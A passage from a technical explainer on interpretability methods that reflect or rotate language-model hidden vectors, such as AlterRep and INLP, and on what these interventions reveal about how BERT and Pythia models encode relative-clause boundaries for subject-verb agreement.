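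### Setting a value and flipping it

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, use a different reflection. They also find directions with INLP, but they reverse all the coordinates whatever their signs:

h − α Σⱼ cⱼwⱼ

In this formula, α = 1 removes the concept and α = 2 gives the exact mirror image, so α = 2 here corresponds to α = 1 in AlterRep. The next table shows the result of each operation on h = (3, −1, 2), with α set to give an exact mirror image in both methods.

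| Operation | Result | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, −1, 2) | positive | negative |
| Removal | (0, 0, 2) | score 0 | score 0 |
| AlterRep, negative | (−3, −1, 2) | negative | negative |
| AlterRep, positive | (3, 1, 2) | positive | positive |
| Whole-subspace flip | (−3, 1, 2) | negative | positive |

The probes classify the original vector differently, and the flip reverses each probe's classification, so they still differ afterward. AlterRep instead sets the concept to a value the experimenter chooses, so all the probes classify the vector the same way.

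Flipping a vector twice restores the original, but setting the concept twice to the same value at α = 1 has the same effect as setting it once. The vectors (3, 1, 2), (3, −1, 2), (−3, 1, 2) and (−3, −1, 2) all have the same negative counterfactual, so the original can't be recovered from the counterfactual alone. The coordinates that AlterRep reverses depend on the vector, so the intervention is not a linear map, even though the probes are linear.

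Which operation is better depends on the question. Hao and Linzen wanted BERT to treat singular subjects as plural and plural subjects as singular. A flip does both with one formula, without anyone having to specify whether each subject is singular or plural. This relies on the assumption that the coordinates together encode grammatical number and that the reversed coordinates encode the opposite number.

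For relative clauses, a flip would be harder to interpret. Suppose BERT correctly encodes the masked verb as outside the clause in most sentences but wrongly encodes it as inside in a few. Flipping would push BERT towards the wrong verb in most sentences and the right verb in the few, and the two effects would partly cancel when averaged. The positive counterfactual puts every vector inside the clause and the negative one puts every vector outside it, so each has one predicted effect on the verb.

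With a single probe, the two ideas are easy to combine by reflecting the vector only if it is on the wrong side of the boundary. Pham and Nguyen do this as the first step of their method, which is meant to make a language model's answers more truthful. If a probe classifies a hidden vector as untruthful, they multiply the vector by the probe's Householder matrix, and otherwise they leave it unchanged. This step is the same as AlterRep's positive counterfactual with m = 1 and α = 1. However, they use the reflection only to define the plane of a rotation. The final vector is the original one, rotated towards its reflection by an angle that a small neural network predicts.

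### How the choice of axes changes the result

The whole-subspace flip depends only on the subspace. If P is the matrix that projects onto the concept subspace, the flip is I − 2P, and P is the same for any set of perpendicular axes that spans the subspace. (With two probe directions, the flip amounts to a half-turn within the subspace, since two perpendicular reflections in a row make a rotation by 180 degrees.)

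Setting signs, unlike removing or flipping the whole subspace, gives a result that depends on the choice of axes, because each coordinate's sign is defined relative to its axis. Suppose the two axes in the example are turned by about 37 degrees, to u₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and u₂ = (−0.6, 0.8, 0). They span the same subspace, so removal still gives (0, 0, 2). The coordinates of h are now 1.8 and −2.6. A whole-subspace flip reverses both and gives (−3, 1, 2), as before. The negative counterfactual keeps −2.6 and changes 1.8 to −1.8, which gives (0.12, −3.16, 2) in the original coordinates instead of the earlier (−3, −1, 2). Its first coordinate is now slightly positive, so the original first probe would narrowly classify it as positive.

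Each of INLP's axes is a trained probe with a known positive side, so the axes aren't arbitrary. But a different penalty on the weights or a different sample of sentences could rotate them somewhat, which would change the counterfactuals even if the subspace stayed almost the same. The small effect of changing m, the number of probes, in the relative-clause experiments doesn't rule this out, because adding a probe leaves the earlier axes unchanged.

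R-LACE supplies a projection matrix but no axes, and the matrix alone is enough for a flip. To set a value, one could project the hidden vectors onto the R-LACE subspace and run INLP inside it. The resulting axes would be perpendicular probe directions, so AlterRep's proof would apply to them.

Published reflections over R-LACE subspaces seem to be rare or nonexistent. Canby and colleagues had both kinds of subspace available but used R-LACE only for removal. The problem of axes may be part of the reason.

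### Boundaries that miss the origin

The proof treats the sign of wⱼ · h as the probe's prediction. That is correct only if the boundary passes through the origin, and it does not when the probe has a nonzero intercept b.

Suppose the first probe in the example has an intercept of 5, so its score on h is 3 + 5 = 8. The negative counterfactual changes the first coordinate from 3 to −3, which lowers the score to −3 + 5 = 2, so the probe still predicts the positive class. In general, reflecting through the origin changes the probe's prediction only if the coordinate is larger in absolute value than the intercept.

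Because AlterRep ignores the intercept, it can also misidentify which side of the probe's boundary a vector starts on. A vector with a first coordinate of −2 has a score of 3, so the probe classifies it as positive. AlterRep uses only the −2, so it treats the vector as already negative and leaves it unchanged when making the negative counterfactual at α = 1.

To reflect about the true boundary, use the whole score instead of the coordinate:

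h − 2(w · h + b)w

In the example, the first coordinate becomes 3 − 2 × 8 = −13, so the new score is −13 + 5 = −8, the negative of the original score. This is the same as Ishibashi and colleagues' formula, where p is any point on the boundary, such as (−5, 0, 0).

AlterRep's formulas can be corrected in the same way. If sⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ is the score of probe j, the negative counterfactual becomes

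h⁻ = h − Σⱼ (sⱼ + α|sⱼ|)wⱼ

and the positive one is h + Σⱼ (α|sⱼ| − sⱼ)wⱼ. Each probe's new score is then −α|sⱼ| or α|sⱼ|, so the proof works again, and when every intercept is zero these are the original formulas. The corrected version no longer preserves length, though. The vector (−13, −1, 2) is about 3.5 times as long as h, and BERT's later layers may not respond sensibly to a vector so unlike the ones they normally receive.

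The mathematics in the INLP paper has no intercept. This did not matter for INLP's original purpose, because removing a probe's direction makes the probe useless whatever its intercept is. An intercept can matter for AlterRep, which uses the same setup to generate counterfactuals.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained their relative-clause probes with scikit-learn, a Python library whose linear support vector machines fit an intercept by default. They do not report turning this off or subtracting the mean from the hidden vectors. If the probes had intercepts, the proof guarantees the signs of the coordinates but not the probes' predictions. Hao and Linzen's formula has no intercept either.

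A test by Canby and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. After AlterRep changed subject number at BERT's last layer, separately trained probes predicted the intended value almost perfectly, which would have been unlikely with a large uncorrected intercept. The test provides little evidence about relative clauses in the middle layers, where the size of the intercepts would be easy to check and report.

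One alternative is to train the probe without an intercept, as Pham and Nguyen do. They treat a hidden vector as a direction with a length, so they want a reflection that changes the direction but not the length. However, if the vectors are not centred, the probe's weights can have the same effect as an intercept. Suppose every vector in the example has 2 as its third number, and the best boundary is where the first number equals −5. The weights (1, 0, 2.5) with no intercept give the same scores as (1, 0, 0) with an intercept of 5, because 2.5 × 2 = 5.

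Reflecting h about this new probe's boundary gives about (0.79, −1, −3.52). The score has gone from 8 to −8, as intended, but most of the change is in the third number, which is unrelated to the concept and is 2 in every real vector in this example. Centring the vectors first avoids this, because the third number is then zero everywhere and the probe can't use it as an intercept. The experimenter subtracts the mean, trains the probe, reflects, and adds the mean back. The boundary then passes through the mean of the data, which is reasonable if the two classes are about equally common and equally spread out.

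### Vectors close to the boundary

A reflection moves a vector by twice its distance from the boundary. In the example, reflecting along w₁ moves h by 6 and reflecting along w₂ moves it by 2. If the first coordinate were 0.1, reflecting along w₁ would change it to −0.1 and move the vector by only 0.2.

Ishibashi and colleagues relied on this property. They found that words without the attribute, such as "person", lay close to the mirror and so hardly moved. The property is more of a drawback for AlterRep, because Ravfogel and colleagues want the probes to class each counterfactual with high confidence, and the proof guarantees only the sign. A probe that classed the original vector with low confidence will class its mirror image with equally low confidence. Because α multiplies the coordinate, increasing α helps least where the coordinate is smallest.

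As a result, the size of the change varies between sentences, and vectors with the largest coordinates move furthest. Where BERT barely encodes whether the verb is inside the clause, reflection leaves the vector almost unchanged, and BERT's choice of verb will probably not change. A weak average effect could therefore mean that BERT makes little use of the concept, or that many of its vectors started close to the boundaries.

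The size of a coordinate also does not measure how accurate its probe is. If the second coordinate in the example were −10, the positive counterfactual would move the vector by 20 along w₂, even if that probe were barely better than chance. So if hidden vectors vary a lot along a late INLP direction, that direction can contribute more to the total change than the direction of the first and most accurate probe.

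Pham and Nguyen's results suggest that crossing the boundary is sometimes not enough to improve accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the correct answer 29.6% of the time on its own, 51.8% with their full method, and 30.1% with the method but without the predicted angle. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 36.4% to 52.3% with the full method, but scored 35.9% without the angle. The reflections may have moved the vectors too little, since a reflection hardly turns a vector whose component along w is small relative to its length. Or the vectors may have moved far enough, but to a part of the truthful side where real hidden vectors seldom lie.

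An experimenter could avoid this unevenness by setting each coordinate to a fixed value, such as the average for the chosen class, so that each probe would give every vector the same score. But this would erase differences within a class, such as how strongly BERT encodes the boundary in one sentence compared with another. AlterRep keeps those differences by preserving the size of each coordinate relative to the others.

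## Choosing how far to push the reflected vector

Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4 for relative clauses, which puts the altered vectors well beyond the mirror image. In the example with h = (3, −1, 2), the negative counterfactual is (−3, −1, 2) at α = 1 and (−12, −4, 2) at α = 4, with lengths of 3.7 and 12.8.

Setting α above 1 is useful because at α = 1 the negative counterfactual may be identical to the original vector, whereas α = 4 exaggerates what BERT already encodes. However, the later layers may then receive a vector unlike any they processed in training.

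### What α does to the vector

α multiplies only the concept coordinates, so the squared length of either counterfactual is

|h₀|² + α²(c₁² + … + cₘ²)

In the example, the squared length after reflection is 4 + 10α², which is 14 at α = 1 and 164 at α = 4. It grows this much because most of the vector's squared length lies in the concept subspace. If a 768-number vector had its squared length spread evenly over all directions, a concept subspace with m = 8 directions would hold about 1% of it, and α = 4 would make the vector only 8% longer. With m = 64, α = 4 would make it 50% longer, and α = 8 would make it two and a half times as long. So a value of α that is harmless for one m may not be for another. Real hidden vectors are less evenly spread, but an experimenter can measure their lengths before and after reflection.

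The coordinates can leave their usual range even when the vector's total length barely changes. Suppose real vectors for words outside relative clauses have first coordinates between −5 and −1. A first coordinate of −3 is within that range, but −12 is far outside it. The probes classify (−12, −4, 2) with high confidence because their scores have quadrupled, but this confidence does not indicate how the rest of BERT will process the vector.

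A large α can also weaken the information that AlterRep is meant to preserve. Each BERT layer rescales its vectors to a standard size after self-attention and again at the end of the layer. If we ignore what self-attention adds and shrink (−12, −4, 2) back to length 3.7, we get about (−3.5, −1.2, 0.6). The third number is unrelated to the concept, but it has shrunk to less than a third of its original value of 2.

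*Angular Steering* (2025), a paper on controlling language models by rotating their hidden vectors, describes the same effect in newer models. Their normalisation step first rescales every vector to a fixed length, which removes any earlier change in length and keeps only the change in direction. However, these models also carry the unnormalised vector forward and add each layer's output to it. Those additions are relatively smaller when the vector is longer, so its length can still affect later layers.

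### Three conventions for α

Hao and Linzen's α is on a different scale. Their formula multiplies each coordinate by 1 − α, so α = 2 gives the exact mirror image, and the α = 5 used for their main results multiplies each coordinate by −4.

This matches AlterRep's α = 4 only on the coordinates that AlterRep flips. In the example, AlterRep's negative counterfactual is (−12, −4, 2), while Hao and Linzen's formula gives (−12, 4, 2). The two vectors have the same length but lie on opposite sides of the second probe's boundary.

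Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023) use a third convention in *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*. They apply AlterRep to the language of a word, using a positive α to push a vector towards one language and a negative α to push it towards the other. Apart from the sign, α has the same scale as in AlterRep.

| Method | Removal | Exact mirror image | Main setting | Effect on each coordinate |
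|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 4 | 4 times the size, with the chosen sign |
| Hao and Linzen | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | 4 times the size, with the opposite sign |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | α = 0 | α = 1 or −1 | α = 3 | 3 times the size, with the chosen sign |

Ravfogel and colleagues require α to be positive, so their formula approaches removal as α approaches 0 but never reaches it. Hao and Linzen expect a vector to encode the opposite number when α is at least 2, but in their formula the coordinates change sign as soon as α exceeds 1. At 1.5, each coordinate is on the other side of the boundary at half its original distance.

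### How sensitive the results are

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the relative-clause experiments on BERT-base with several values of α and found similar trends. They measured the probability of error, which is the probability BERT assigns to the wrong verb form divided by the total probability it assigns to "is" and "are".

The exception was in control sentences such as "The officer [MASK] nice", which have no relative clause, so the positive counterfactual should make no difference. At α = 8, and less so at α = 6, it also raised the probability of error in these sentences, though much less than in sentences where a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. The published setting of α = 4 is therefore not far below the point where side effects appear.

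Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a large α may move the vectors too far from their normal distribution. Leakage could produce the same result, because α also amplifies any information about subject number in the concept subspace. Splitting the control sentences by subject number would help distinguish these explanations. If the vectors are too far from their normal distribution, errors would probably rise for singular and plural subjects alike. Leakage would push every verb towards the same number, so errors would rise for one kind of subject and fall, or stay near zero, for the other.

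The trends were also similar for different values of m. With 32 or 64 directions, however, the intervention affected control sentences at the embedding layer, before BERT has mixed in information from other words. The vector for [MASK] at that layer depends only on the placeholder and its position, so it can't represent where a clause ends beyond what can be inferred from position. Ravfogel and colleagues suspect that the subspace had picked up spurious information that BERT uses for agreement. This is a good reason to keep m small even when the main results look the same.

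Hao and Linzen tested nine settings, with α at 2, 3 or 5 and the number of directions, k, at 2, 4 or 8. The overall pattern was the same in all nine, but the effect on verbs grew with both α and k. They focused on α = 5 and k = 8 because this setting had the largest effect. That suits their aim of testing whether reflection can reverse BERT's choice of verb at all. It is less suitable for estimating how much BERT relies on a concept, because the estimate depends on how far the grid extends.

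They also checked for damage by applying the intervention to words other than nouns and verbs and measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts words less well. Changing these words along the number directions did not increase perplexity, whereas changing them along 8 random directions multiplied it by 52.8 on average. So the damage from multiplying coordinates by −4 depends on the subspace. But words without grammatical number may have small coordinates on the number directions, so the intervention may have hardly moved them. The check left out nouns and verbs, which the intervention probably moves furthest.

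A stronger push can change the target concept more but also disturb other concepts. Canby and colleagues found this in Pythia-160M, a small GPT-type model, using gradient-based methods, which move a hidden vector in the direction that most changes a non-linear probe's prediction. The settings that most changed the model's choice of verb were stronger than the most reliable settings. They changed the target concept almost completely, but they also changed the other concept more than the most reliable settings did.

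Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar limit when they changed language in two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. As α grew, words in the original language (say, English) kept losing probability, while the gains for words in the target language (say, Spanish) levelled off and sometimes reversed. They attribute this to damage from the intervention. The logarithm of a word's probability can fall without limit, even while the model is breaking down, so rising Spanish probabilities are a better guide to the right α than falling English ones.

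The number of INLP rounds was also hard to choose. XLM-R needed around 32 rounds before a probe could no longer tell the two languages apart, and by then the model's most likely completions were gibberish. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore limited the rounds to keep masked-word accuracy above 90% on their test, which allowed 4 rounds with probes trained on single-language sentences and 16 with probes trained on mixed-language ones. They warn that other settings could lead to different results.

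### Why Canby and colleagues' best value was 0.1

In BERT's final layer, Canby and colleagues got their best results from AlterRep at α = 0.1, a fortieth of the value Ravfogel and colleagues used for relative clauses. Part of the reason is that the two groups had different goals. Canby and colleagues chose α to maximise reliability, a score that is highest when the target concept changes fully and another concept stays the same, as measured by separately trained probes. Once those probes detect the new value perfectly, increasing α further can only lower the score. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to change the verb BERT predicted, and their strongest effects came from intervening in middle layers, where several later layers could dilute the change.

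This is probably only part of the explanation. If the probe directions have length 1, α = 0.1 turns (3, −1, 2) into (−0.3, −0.1, 2), which is almost the same as the (0, 0, 2) that removal leaves. Yet removal scored 0.33 for completeness and reflection scored 1.00. Such a small extra step seems unlikely to make so much difference unless reflection also used many more directions.

The lengths of the probes' weight vectors could explain this. The formula in Canby and colleagues' preprint uses w · h without dividing by the length of w. If a weight vector had length 6 and the code did not rescale it, (w · h)w would be 36 times the true projection, and α = 0.1 would multiply the coordinate by 3.6.

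The same formula also appears to contain a misprint, because it multiplies w · h by h where AlterRep multiplies it by w. Taken literally, with α = 0.1, the negative counterfactual in the example would be

(0, 0, 2) − 0.1 × (3 + 1) × (3, −1, 2) = (−1.2, 0.4, 1.2)

The second coordinate now has the wrong sign, and the third number has changed although it should have stayed at 2. The positive counterfactual would be worse, because if all of a vector's coordinates were negative, they would all stay negative. A method like this could hardly have scored 1.00 for completeness, so the code very likely uses w.

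Anyone reusing the value 0.1 should first check the code or the published version. Papers would be easier to compare if each reported its multiplier for coordinates measured along directions of length 1.

### Keeping the length fixed

Householder pseudo-rotation, Pham and Nguyen's method for making answers more truthful, avoids the problem of length by turning the vector instead of stretching it. If γ is the angle that their neural network predicts and δ is the angle between the original vector and its reflection, the final vector is

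(sin γ / sin δ) × reflection + (sin(δ − γ) / sin δ) × original

When γ = δ, this gives the reflection itself. The angle between (3, −1, 2) and its reflection along w₁ is about 107 degrees, so a turn of 60 degrees goes only part of the way, to about (−0.4, −1.7, 3.3). The length is still 3.7 and the vector has just crossed the boundary, but the second and third numbers have changed, even though the probe uses neither.

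With one probe direction, any push stronger than an exact reflection must change the vector's length or its nullspace part. Fixing both leaves only two possible coordinates along the probe direction, c and −c, so the exact mirror image is the only change of concept that preserves both.

Pham and Nguyen care about length because they found vectors within a layer have roughly equal lengths in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. They compared their method with inference-time intervention (ITI), an earlier method that adds a multiple of a fixed vector. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on the TruthfulQA questions were as follows.

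| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.6% |
| ITI, multiplier 15 | 6.4% | 2.2% | 33.7% |
| ITI, multiplier 200 | 14.2% | 20.1% | 23.7% |
| Householder pseudo-rotation | 28.9% | 6.6% | 51.8% |

Pseudo-rotation left perplexity on ordinary text at 13.7, the same as for the unedited model, while ITI with a multiplier of 50 raised it to 134. This does not show that keeping each vector's length constant made the difference, because pseudo-rotation also chooses a separate angle for each vector, while ITI moves every vector by the same amount in the same direction.

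Predicting the angle makes the method less useful for testing what a model uses, because the network has to learn where the vectors should end up from pairs of truthful and untruthful answers, and the experimenter no longer sets the strength of the change. *Angular Steering* lets the experimenter choose the angle and rotates vectors by that amount in a fixed plane. It points out that if length stays constant, removing a direction amounts to rotating the vector until it is at 90 degrees to that direction.

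*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) keeps the additive edit but limits the damage by rescaling the edited vector to its original length and clamping its coordinate on the edited direction to a set range. Rescaling would work poorly for AlterRep because it shrinks the nullspace part, as in the earlier example. Clamping would leave that part unchanged. If real vectors of the chosen class have first coordinates between −5 and −1, the experimenter could replace −12 with −5.

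More recent evidence suggests that direction matters more than length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained linear probes on hidden vectors, on the same vectors rescaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. The probes did about as well on the rescaled vectors as on the originals, but were close to chance on the lengths alone. An edit that preserves length can still turn a vector too far, and the paper found that two length-preserving methods differed in how well they traded control against text quality.

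### A procedure for choosing α and m

There is no standard way to choose the two settings. The evidence supports a procedure that fixes both before the experimenter looks at the sentences of interest:

1. Divide the sentences into three sets, one for training the INLP probes, one for choosing the settings and one for the final test. Keep the nouns and verbs in the three sets different where possible.
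2. Subtract the mean from the hidden vectors, and scale each probe direction to length 1, so that α has its usual meaning.
3. Measure each probe's accuracy on the second set. Stop adding directions when a new probe is barely better than chance.
4. For several values of m up to that limit, try α at 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Record the altered vectors' lengths, and count how many coordinates fall outside the range of real vectors of the chosen class.
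5. Apply both counterfactuals to control sentences. These should include sentences without relative clauses and sentences like "The skater the officer loves [MASK] happy", in which both nouns have the same number. Discard any setting that changes the probability of error by more than a limit chosen in advance, such as one percentage point, and check singular and plural subjects separately.
6. Train new probes on separate sentences in which the concept is uncorrelated with subject number. Among the remaining settings, choose the smallest α at which these probes nearly always read the intended value.
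7. Run the final test once with the chosen setting, and report the neighbouring settings and random subspaces of the same rank beside it.

Step 6 uses new probes because the INLP probes give the intended answer at any positive α. The step also avoids choosing the setting with the largest effect on verbs, since that effect is what the experiment is meant to measure. A small α may pass this step and still have no effect on the verb, because later layers can respond differently from probes. The neighbouring settings in step 7 would reveal this.

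If every value of α that changes the new probes' answers also disturbs the control sentences, the subspace probably carries other information. The experimenter then needs better-balanced training sentences or another way of finding the directions.

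## Relative-clause boundaries in BERT

Ravfogel and colleagues trained their relative-clause probes on one set of sentences and measured BERT's choice of verb on another, which used different templates and a different tense. An effect on the second set is therefore unlikely to come from quirks of the probes' training sentences.

### Training sentences

The training set had 4,800 sentences for each of five clause types. An object relative describes a noun that is the object of the clause's verb, and a subject relative describes one that is the subject. Speakers can reduce some of these clauses by leaving out their opening words.

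| Clause type | Example |
|---|---|
| Object relative | the conspiracy that the employee welcomed |
| Reduced object relative | the conspiracy the employee welcomed |
| Passive relative | the conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee |
| Reduced passive relative | the conspiracy welcomed by the employee |
| Subject relative | the employee that welcomed the conspiracy |

Two further sets of 4,800 sentences had no relative clause and joined two verbs with "and", as in "The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the beautiful country". These coordination sentences use nearly the same words in nearly the same order as the others. Without them, a probe could have identified relative clauses by word position, because the words right after the first noun would always have been inside one.

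The word "book", for instance, is a positive example in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and a negative one in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". Words outside the clause in the first sentence, such as "cousin", are also negative examples. BERT mixes information between tokens, so any word's vector may encode that the sentence contains a relative clause somewhere. If relative-clause sentences had supplied only positive examples, a probe could have used that information as another shortcut.

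Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP separately for each clause type, using linear support vector machines as probes, and obtained five subspaces of m = 8 directions each. All the training verbs were in the past tense, which keeps the distinction between singular and plural verb forms out of the subspaces.

### Test sentences and predictions

Ravfogel and colleagues took most of their test sentences from an agreement test that Marvin and Linzen published in 2018, and they added passive clauses. They used 1,750 sentences per construction. Some had an attractor inside the clause, and in others both nouns had the same number. The main verb was always "is" or "are", since both are very common.

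For each sentence, they masked the main verb, replaced only the [MASK] vector with a counterfactual at α = 4, and computed the probability of error. They repeated this for the input embeddings and each of the 12 layers, one at a time.

They made three predictions for a model that follows English grammar:

1. In sentences with an attractor, the positive counterfactual (inside the clause) raises the probability of error, and the negative one (outside) lowers it.
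2. Neither counterfactual changes the probability of error in other sentences.
3. If all clause types share one representation of the boundary, a subspace from one type has the same effect on sentences with another type.

The second prediction covers relative clauses without attractors, simple sentences such as "The officer [MASK] nice", and sentences such as "The bankers knew the officer [MASK] nice". In the last type, the masked verb is inside an embedded clause that is the object of "knew" and doesn't modify a noun. If BERT encoded the boundaries of all embedded clauses in the same way, the negative counterfactual would place the verb outside the clause, and BERT should then match it to "bankers".

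The first prediction follows from grammar for object relatives such as "the skater the officers love", but not for the other three types. In "The officers that love the skater [MASK] nice", both the clause's verb and the main verb agree with "officers", so "are" is the correct form both inside and outside the clause. The same is true of passive relatives. But Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate the prediction with this sentence, and they average their results over all five types.

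### Results in BERT-base

Without intervention, BERT preferred the right verb in 95% of the sentences with attractors, and its probability of error averaged 8%. Ravfogel and colleagues first used subspaces from the same clause type as the test sentence. Interventions in layers 5 to 8 had roughly the predicted effect. The positive counterfactual raised the probability of error most in layer 7, by 14 percentage points to about 22%. The negative counterfactual lowered it only in layers 5 and 6, by at most 2 points, and the error bars before and after the intervention overlapped.

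The negative counterfactual could lower the 8% figure by at most 8 points, so its 2-point fall is a quarter of the largest possible fall. The positive counterfactual's 14-point rise is only about 15% of the largest possible rise. The negative counterfactual also moves most vectors less than the positive one does. For example, if a vector's coordinate on one probe direction is −2, on the "outside" side, then at α = 4 the negative counterfactual changes it to −8, a move of 6, and the positive one changes it to 8, a move of 10.

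BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb in only about one in twenty sentences, which left little room for improvement, so Ravfogel and colleagues looked at those sentences separately. The negative counterfactual lowered the probability of error in them by up to 16 percentage points, with the largest drop again in layer 6. In tests with several values of m, it switched BERT's preference to the right verb in up to 30% of these sentences.

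This is better evidence that the negative counterfactual works, but the way they selected the sentences somewhat exaggerates the effect. In each, the probability of error starts above 50%, so a disturbance that merely makes BERT less certain will tend to lower it. They report results with random subspaces for all the attractor sentences together but not for this subset, so general damage could account for part of the 16 points.

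Averaging over clause types also makes the main result harder to interpret. If the whole 14-point rise in error came from the two object-relative types, and all clause types had the same number of sentences, error in those two would have risen by about 35 points. That would be strong evidence that BERT uses the boundary as grammar requires. If error rose just as much in subject relatives, BERT would be matching the verb to a noun that isn't the subject of either clause. Separate results for each clause type would distinguish these two cases.

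### Controls

Neither counterfactual significantly changed the probability of error in any of the three kinds of control sentence. This is evidence against leakage of grammatical number, which would have raised errors for either singular or plural subjects.

The controls are weaker evidence against the possibility that the edit only loosened BERT's link between the verb and its subject, making BERT rely more on nearby nouns. Errors would then rise only in sentences with attractors, because the simple sentences and the sentences without attractors have either no other noun or one with the same number as the subject. The clause-boundary explanation also predicts this pattern.

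Ravfogel and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with ten random subspaces. Editing in these subspaces sometimes changed the probability of error slightly, but not in the predicted pattern. So altering eight arbitrary directions isn't enough to produce the predicted effect. However, the vectors may have smaller coordinates in a random subspace of the same rank, in which case the random edits moved them less. A stricter control would also match the distance moved.

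The two counterfactuals also serve as controls for each other, because they have the same length and differ only in the signs of their concept coordinates. Damage from an unusually long vector should affect both alike, but in layers 5 and 6 they shifted the probability of error in opposite directions. The comparison isn't perfect, since the positive counterfactual usually lies further from the original vector.

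### Layers and model sizes

Probe accuracy was over 90% at every layer after the embeddings, but interventions at layers 2 and 11 worked less well than those at layer 7. This suggests that probe accuracy doesn't show where BERT uses the boundary.

Interventions in the outer layers may have had no effect because the experimenters altered only the [MASK] vector. After an early intervention, self-attention in later layers could recover the boundary from the vectors of the other words. By the last few layers, BERT may already have selected a singular or plural verb. Another possible reason is the non-linearity of the later layers, which makes Ravfogel and colleagues cautious about negative results. The lack of an effect therefore doesn't show that BERT makes no use of the boundary information in the outer layers.

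They found a similar concentration in the middle layers of most other BERT models:

| Model | Layers | Numbers per vector | Layers with a predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 12–17 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 5–8 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 512 | 4–5 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 512 | 2 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 256 | 3 |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | none |

The evidence from the smaller models is weaker. Random subspaces disturbed them more than they disturbed BERT-base, perhaps because eight directions make up 6% of BERT-tiny's space but only 1% of BERT-base's. For these models, the table lists only layers where the effect exceeded that of random subspaces. In those layers, the positive counterfactual raised the probability of error and the negative one did not, which matches the first prediction.

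### Transfer between clause types

Ravfogel and colleagues also applied each subspace to sentences with the other four clause types and found a similar pattern with smaller effects. They conclude that BERT's representation of clause boundaries is partly shared across types and partly specific to each. In their abstract they go a little further and suggest that BERT represents relative clauses as an abstract linguistic category. Millière also reads the result as evidence that BERT uses boundary information in a generalisable way.

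The published averages do not show which types of relative clause share part of their representation, and how abstract the shared part is depends on this. There are 20 ways to take a subspace from one type and test it on another. Four of them pair a full clause with its reduced version, such as "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed" and "the conspiracy the employee welcomed". These differ only by the word "that", so transfer between them requires little abstraction. Transfer between object and subject relatives would be much better evidence of abstraction, because both the word order and the role of the modified noun change.

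All the sentences came from templates, and in the test sentences the relative clause always came between the subject and the main verb. BERT might represent something narrower than relative clauses, such as relative clauses in that position, or something broader.

### How wide the category is

The sentences about bankers and officers are evidence against the subspaces encoding the boundaries of embedded clauses in general. If they did, the negative counterfactual should have increased errors on those sentences, but it had no significant effect. This result doesn't rule out an effect too small to detect.

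Ravfogel and colleagues did not test prepositional phrases, which can also separate a subject from its verb. A later study of a different model suggests that they should have. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) breaks down the hidden vectors of Pythia-70M, a very small GPT-type model, into features that people can often interpret, and traces which features influence the verb. For agreement across a relative clause, some features detected the subject's number. Others detected the start of a relative clause or a prepositional phrase, and helped to carry the number to the end of the clause. Pythia-70M handled the two structures in mostly the same way, whereas agreement inside a relative clause relied on a more distinct set of features. (The part of the network that the paper examined by hand accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.)

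BERT's category might also be "phrase that modifies the subject". Applying the positive counterfactual to "The skater near the officers [MASK] happy", which has no relative clause, would test this. If the subspace is specific to relative clauses, the edit should have little effect. If errors rose, either the category is broader than relative clauses or the edit weakens BERT's use of the subject in general.

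Larger models also seem to use the same components to carry number to the verb in different sentence structures. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) searched Pythia-1B for the components that carry number across a prepositional phrase, and found that 18 neurons and one attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) were mainly responsible. Copying these components' activity from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number produced 83% of the change in verb preference that changing the subject itself would cause. With no further search, the same components produced 89% of the change across subject relatives, 80% across object relatives, and 82% in natural sentences from Wikipedia.

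So Pythia-1B doesn't need a separate route for relative clauses once it has found the subject, but it may still use clause boundaries to find it. Yao and colleagues didn't examine how the attention head selects the right noun, the step where a boundary would matter most.

Linguists often group relative clauses with questions and other filler-gap constructions, in which a word or phrase (the filler) appears early in the sentence and leaves a gap where it would normally stand. In "the boy who the man liked", "liked" has no object after it, and neither does "like" in "Who did the man like?". In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether Pythia models process seven such constructions in the same way.

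Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses pairs of sentences such as "The boy who the man liked" and "The boy and the man liked". The first should continue with a word like "was", and the second with an object like "him". DAS takes a hidden vector from the second sentence and replaces its coordinate along a single learned direction with the coordinate from the first sentence. Training adjusts the direction until this swap makes the model predict "was". The new coordinate comes from a real sentence rather than from a reflection, as in AlterRep. But unlike AlterRep's probes, DAS trains on the model's output, so it can find a direction that changes the output without representing the concept.

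Directions that DAS had learned from other constructions worked on a new one much better than on two control tasks, so the models share some of this processing. Transfer to and from relative clauses was weaker than for most of the other constructions, although relative clauses were the most common of the seven. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that they occur often enough for models to develop a separate mechanism for them. This fits the idea that relative clauses form a category, but the experiment used only object relatives and tested whether the model predicts a missing object rather than where it places the end of the clause.

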